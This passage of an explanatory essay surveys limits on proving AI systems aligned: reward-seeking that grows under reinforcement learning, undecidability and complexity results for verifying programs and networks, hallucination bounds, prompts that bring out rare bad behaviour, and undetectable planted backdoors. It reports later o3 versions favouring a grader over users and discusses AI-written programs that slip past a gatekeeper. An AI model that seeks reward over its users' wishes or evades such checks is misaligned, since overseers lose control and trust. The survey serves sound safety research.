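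Tests are more revealing when they put the possible motives in conflict. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. This result is evidence about a motive that ordinary tests would not detect, but the researchers had to know which motives to compare.

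A theory of how reinforcement learning spreads such motives might predict them before anyone looks for them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to examine when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a habit that works in only one kind of task starts with a weight of 10%, seeking reward starts at 0.1%, and each training update multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01. After 1,000 updates on a single kind of task, the habit is still 100 times as common as seeking reward. If the developer instead spreads the updates evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit gets ten updates and grows by about 10%. All 1,000 updates strengthen seeking reward, which grows about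 21,000-fold and becomes far more common than any of the habits.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. Initial tendencies also matter, because Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training most strongly reinforces what a model already tends to do. Developers might therefore prevent some bad motives by shaping the model before reinforcement learning begins.

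According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, seeking reward is one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. So far, these theories predict only which way training pushes a model. A guarantee would need a bound on the probability that a particular training run produces a bad motive, and nobody has proved such a bound for a real language model.

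## Undecidability, computational hardness and other limits on proof

Some guarantees are missing because nobody has found a proof yet, and others because mathematicians have proved that no method can provide them. Several recent papers use impossibility theorems to argue that nobody can ever verify that an AI system is aligned. Most of the theorems are correct, but they prove something weaker, typically that no single method works for every program, network or prompt.

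### Rice's theorem

A *semantic* property of a program concerns what the program does, such as never revealing a customer's address, rather than how its code is written, such as having fewer than 100 lines. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem: no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell whether any program ever reveals an address. To find out whether some program M stops, they could write a new program that does two things:

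1. Run M without showing any of its output.
2. If M stops, print a customer's address.

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever reveals an address. For any program M, we can write a new program that reveals an address exactly when M stops. The checker could then determine whether M stops, which would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for other semantic properties.

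The theorem doesn't rule out proving a semantic property of one particular program. The Lean proof about refunds is one example, and the theorems that Anthropic's agents proved about open-source libraries are others.

A language model with a maximum prompt and answer length is also finite. With greedy decoding, somebody could in principle run it on every prompt and check every answer, so the question is decidable. But for prompts of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 10^517,609 prompts to run.

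### Building only machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build only systems that always stop. In their example, a network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of L bits, so a checker can try all 2^L inputs. Since that takes too long, they suggest running a judge program on each output and returning a harmless standard answer whenever the judge rejects it. The system then always satisfies the judge, but they say the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

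Agents complicate this because they call the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

The paper's broader claim, that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, holds only if the inputs also have a maximum length, as they do in the L-bit example. Without that limit, a program can read a number n, run M for n steps, print an address if M has stopped by then, and halt. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n only if M never stops, so deciding its safety would again solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

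Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness doesn't help, citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But the theorem is about all finite structures at once, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the question is decidable for any fixed one. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the online shop, which only needs a verdict on its own assistant.

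The objection is stronger for a system that rewrites itself, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be certified as permanently safe. That is too strong in practice, since an operator can preserve the guarantee by refusing every change that lacks a new proof, although this would also mean refusing some safe changes.

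### The finite-rulebook theorem

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies rulebooks in which every approval requires evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper proves that no such rulebook approves all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

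Running a program for long enough will reveal a violation if there is one, but no finite run can confirm that a violation will never happen. For example, suppose a program checks each even number from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is true.

Even violations of two other requirements can't always be confirmed. One is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. If the program has published something for one value of the secret and nothing yet for another, it may be leaking the secret or just be slow. The other requirement is that the program must eventually answer every request.

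Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for the rulebook's approval of its own code and takes the forbidden action if it finds it. A correct rulebook can't approve this program, because approval would make it unsafe. The search therefore fails, and the program is safe but unapproved. It needs little code beyond the rulebook's checking code. For four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, the extra part took fewer than 950 characters. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is correct can see that the missed program is safe and add it to the rulebook, but the enlarged rulebook then misses another safe program.

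A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Of 2.2 million random programs with up to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30% of the longest unsafe programs, while a test of 128 steps missed none. These results offer little reassurance if the AI system writing the programs is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

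The gatekeeper can still reject some safe programs, as long as the set it approves is checkable and includes everything it must allow and nothing forbidden. For example, the verifier for eBPF, which lets programs run inside an operating system's kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe. An operator loses nothing when the gatekeeper rejects a program that searches for its own approval. Pérez-Acle says that the theorems are about the worst case and give no probability of harm.

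### Questions that are decidable but hard

Even when an algorithm exists, it may take too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results of this kind, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) adds others.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" does. "Is this network safe on every input?" is usually in coNP, because one unsafe input proves that the answer is no. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

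| System | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Does some permitted input give a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
| Flexible class of policies | Is the policy safe on every input? | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | Is there a trigger, from a finite alphabet, that causes a planted behaviour? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level above NP and coNP |
| Simplified transformer | Does it accept any text at all? | EXPSPACE-complete |

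The proofs encode other hard problems in a network. Wurm encodes logical formulas made of clauses such as "a or not b or c", where each variable is 0 or 1. For this clause, the network calculates s = a + (1 − b) + c and caps it at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network outputs the sum of these results over all clauses, and extra units ensure that fractional inputs never score higher than whole ones. With m clauses, the output reaches m if and only if some choice of values makes every clause true. A verifier that could quickly prove limits on any network's output could therefore quickly solve any such formula, but every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

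Searching for a planted trigger is harder because the verifier has to consider every possible trigger and, for each one, every input. Wurm shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a reasonable number of ordinary robustness checks can't replace this search in general.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove the EXPSPACE result for a model in which each attention head reads exactly one position. They show that a fairly small transformer of this kind can count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for N = 6. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts may be about that long, so a verifier may have to track an enormous computation. This hardness is unconditional, but it depends on texts far longer than any real model can read. If the text has a modest maximum length, a single bad text is again short evidence, and the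 problem returns to coNP.

### Networks designed for verification

These results all concern the hardest networks in a class, which designers can avoid by choosing a network that is easy to check. Suppose the shop uses a small ReLU network to calculate compensation from a parcel's value and its delay, and none of the weights is negative. Raising an input then never lowers the output, so running the network once with the highest permitted value and the longest permitted delay gives the maximum compensation. The network that encodes formulas can't take this form because it needs negative weights for "not b" and for the cap.

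Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding small random noise to every weight in a network leaves exact verification hard on average. The hard networks are therefore not isolated exceptions, and making a network easy to verify takes deliberate design rather than random changes.

Language models don't have such a design, and bound propagation already gives loose bounds for much smaller networks. But a theorem that verification is hard for a class of networks doesn't prove that it is hard for a particular trained model in that class.

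*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves coNP-completeness by a standard kind of argument, encoding logical formulas as policies. It also draws the much stronger conclusions that alignment through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction and that the set of safe policies has zero volume. Yao's reason for the second claim is that a small change to the weights can always make a safe policy unsafe, so the safe set contains no solid region. This is wrong for a network that stays well within its safety limits, because it remains safe after a sufficiently small change. Even a set with no solid region can have positive volume. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no interval, yet a random number between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, but the expected number would be zero if the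 safe set had zero volume.

Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI system will search for the situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input. The complexity theorems, however, are about the networks that are hardest to verify, and a network can be both safe on every input and easy to verify, like the one that calculates compensation.

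Großmann's paper claims less than its title suggests. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions and that the complexity results are worst-case, but denies that any general procedure can certify alignment across open-ended uses. This is a reasonable reading of the theorems.

### Facts that appear only once

Other limits are statistical, and more computing power doesn't remove them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often calibrated models make up facts. A model is *calibrated* if the statements it gives a certain probability make up that share of natural text.

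The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of new birthday statements in natural text should be about facts missing from the training text, according to an estimation method that goes back to Turing. A model that only repeated the birthdays it had learned would give them a total probability of 100%, although they make up only about 80% of such statements. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% to birthdays it has never seen. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the statements the model generates about unseen birthdays will be false.

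Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, they prove that with probability at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, with s = 20% and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. The original bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. For birthdays that comes to 82 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

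Ordinary training on text tends to keep δ small because it pushes log loss down. If a model gives its more likely statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities lowers the loss.

The assumptions limit what one can conclude about a real model. *Innovation* (2026), which examines the original bound, points out that the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, unless one assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the numerical relationship varied widely between models and datasets. It also notes that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown.

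The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to make up arithmetic results, or books and articles that the training text mentions many times. Kalai and colleagues add that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates, by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system isn't calibrated, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The shop's assistant can likewise look up a parcel in the shop's records instead of relying on what it learned in training.

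Kalai et al. attribute the persistence of hallucination partly to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is right more than 90% of the time. The model then leaves more questions unanswered, just as risk control must withhold a minimum share of answers.

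### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Training that makes a bad behaviour rare may not keep it rare for every prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where the bad part has weight α. A prompt changes the weights. They prove that however small α is, some prompt brings the whole model within ε of the bad part's level of behaviour, and that the length of this prompt in sentences need be no more than

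(1/β) × ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

where β measures how clearly the two parts differ with each sentence. Making α a million times smaller adds only 13.8/β to this length. With their estimates of β, between 5 and 20, that is at most three sentences. Reward training with a KL penalty can shrink the bad part but never remove it.

Non-zero probability is not enough for the theorem to guarantee that some prompt can bring out a behaviour, although people sometimes summarise it that way. For example, a model that insults one customer in a hundred regardless of its prompt can't be prompted to do so more often. The proof also requires that the bad part of the mixture behaves badly after every prompt, and that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such parts from a real model, so they trained a separate model to stand in for the bad one.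 Llama 2 13B's behaviour deteriorated much as the theory predicted, which supports the mixture as an approximation but doesn't prove it.

The theorem covers a model with fixed weights and no further controls. The formula implies that a more thoroughly aligned model requires a longer prompt to make it misbehave, so limiting prompt length may help. Added controls such as masks and VALID still give guarantees that hold for every prompt.

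### Cryptographic limits

Two further results use cryptography. Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues (2026) proved that, for some language models, no efficient input filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wurm cites a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that someone can plant hidden behaviour in a network so that no efficient test can distinguish that network from an honestly trained one.

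Both results show that such models can exist, not that ordinary models are like this. They also depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. Breaking keys of one length wouldn't refute such an assumption, because the assumption is about how quickly the difficulty grows as keys get longer. A fast general method would refute it, and the impossibility proof would no longer apply. That alone wouldn't provide a working filter or detector, since Wurm's result on triggers doesn't use cryptography and would still hold.

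A company that buys a model from a stranger therefore can't rely on testing to find a planted behaviour. It can control who trains the model and limit what the model can do. The shop's €50 payment limit, for example, holds whether or not the model contains a hidden trigger.
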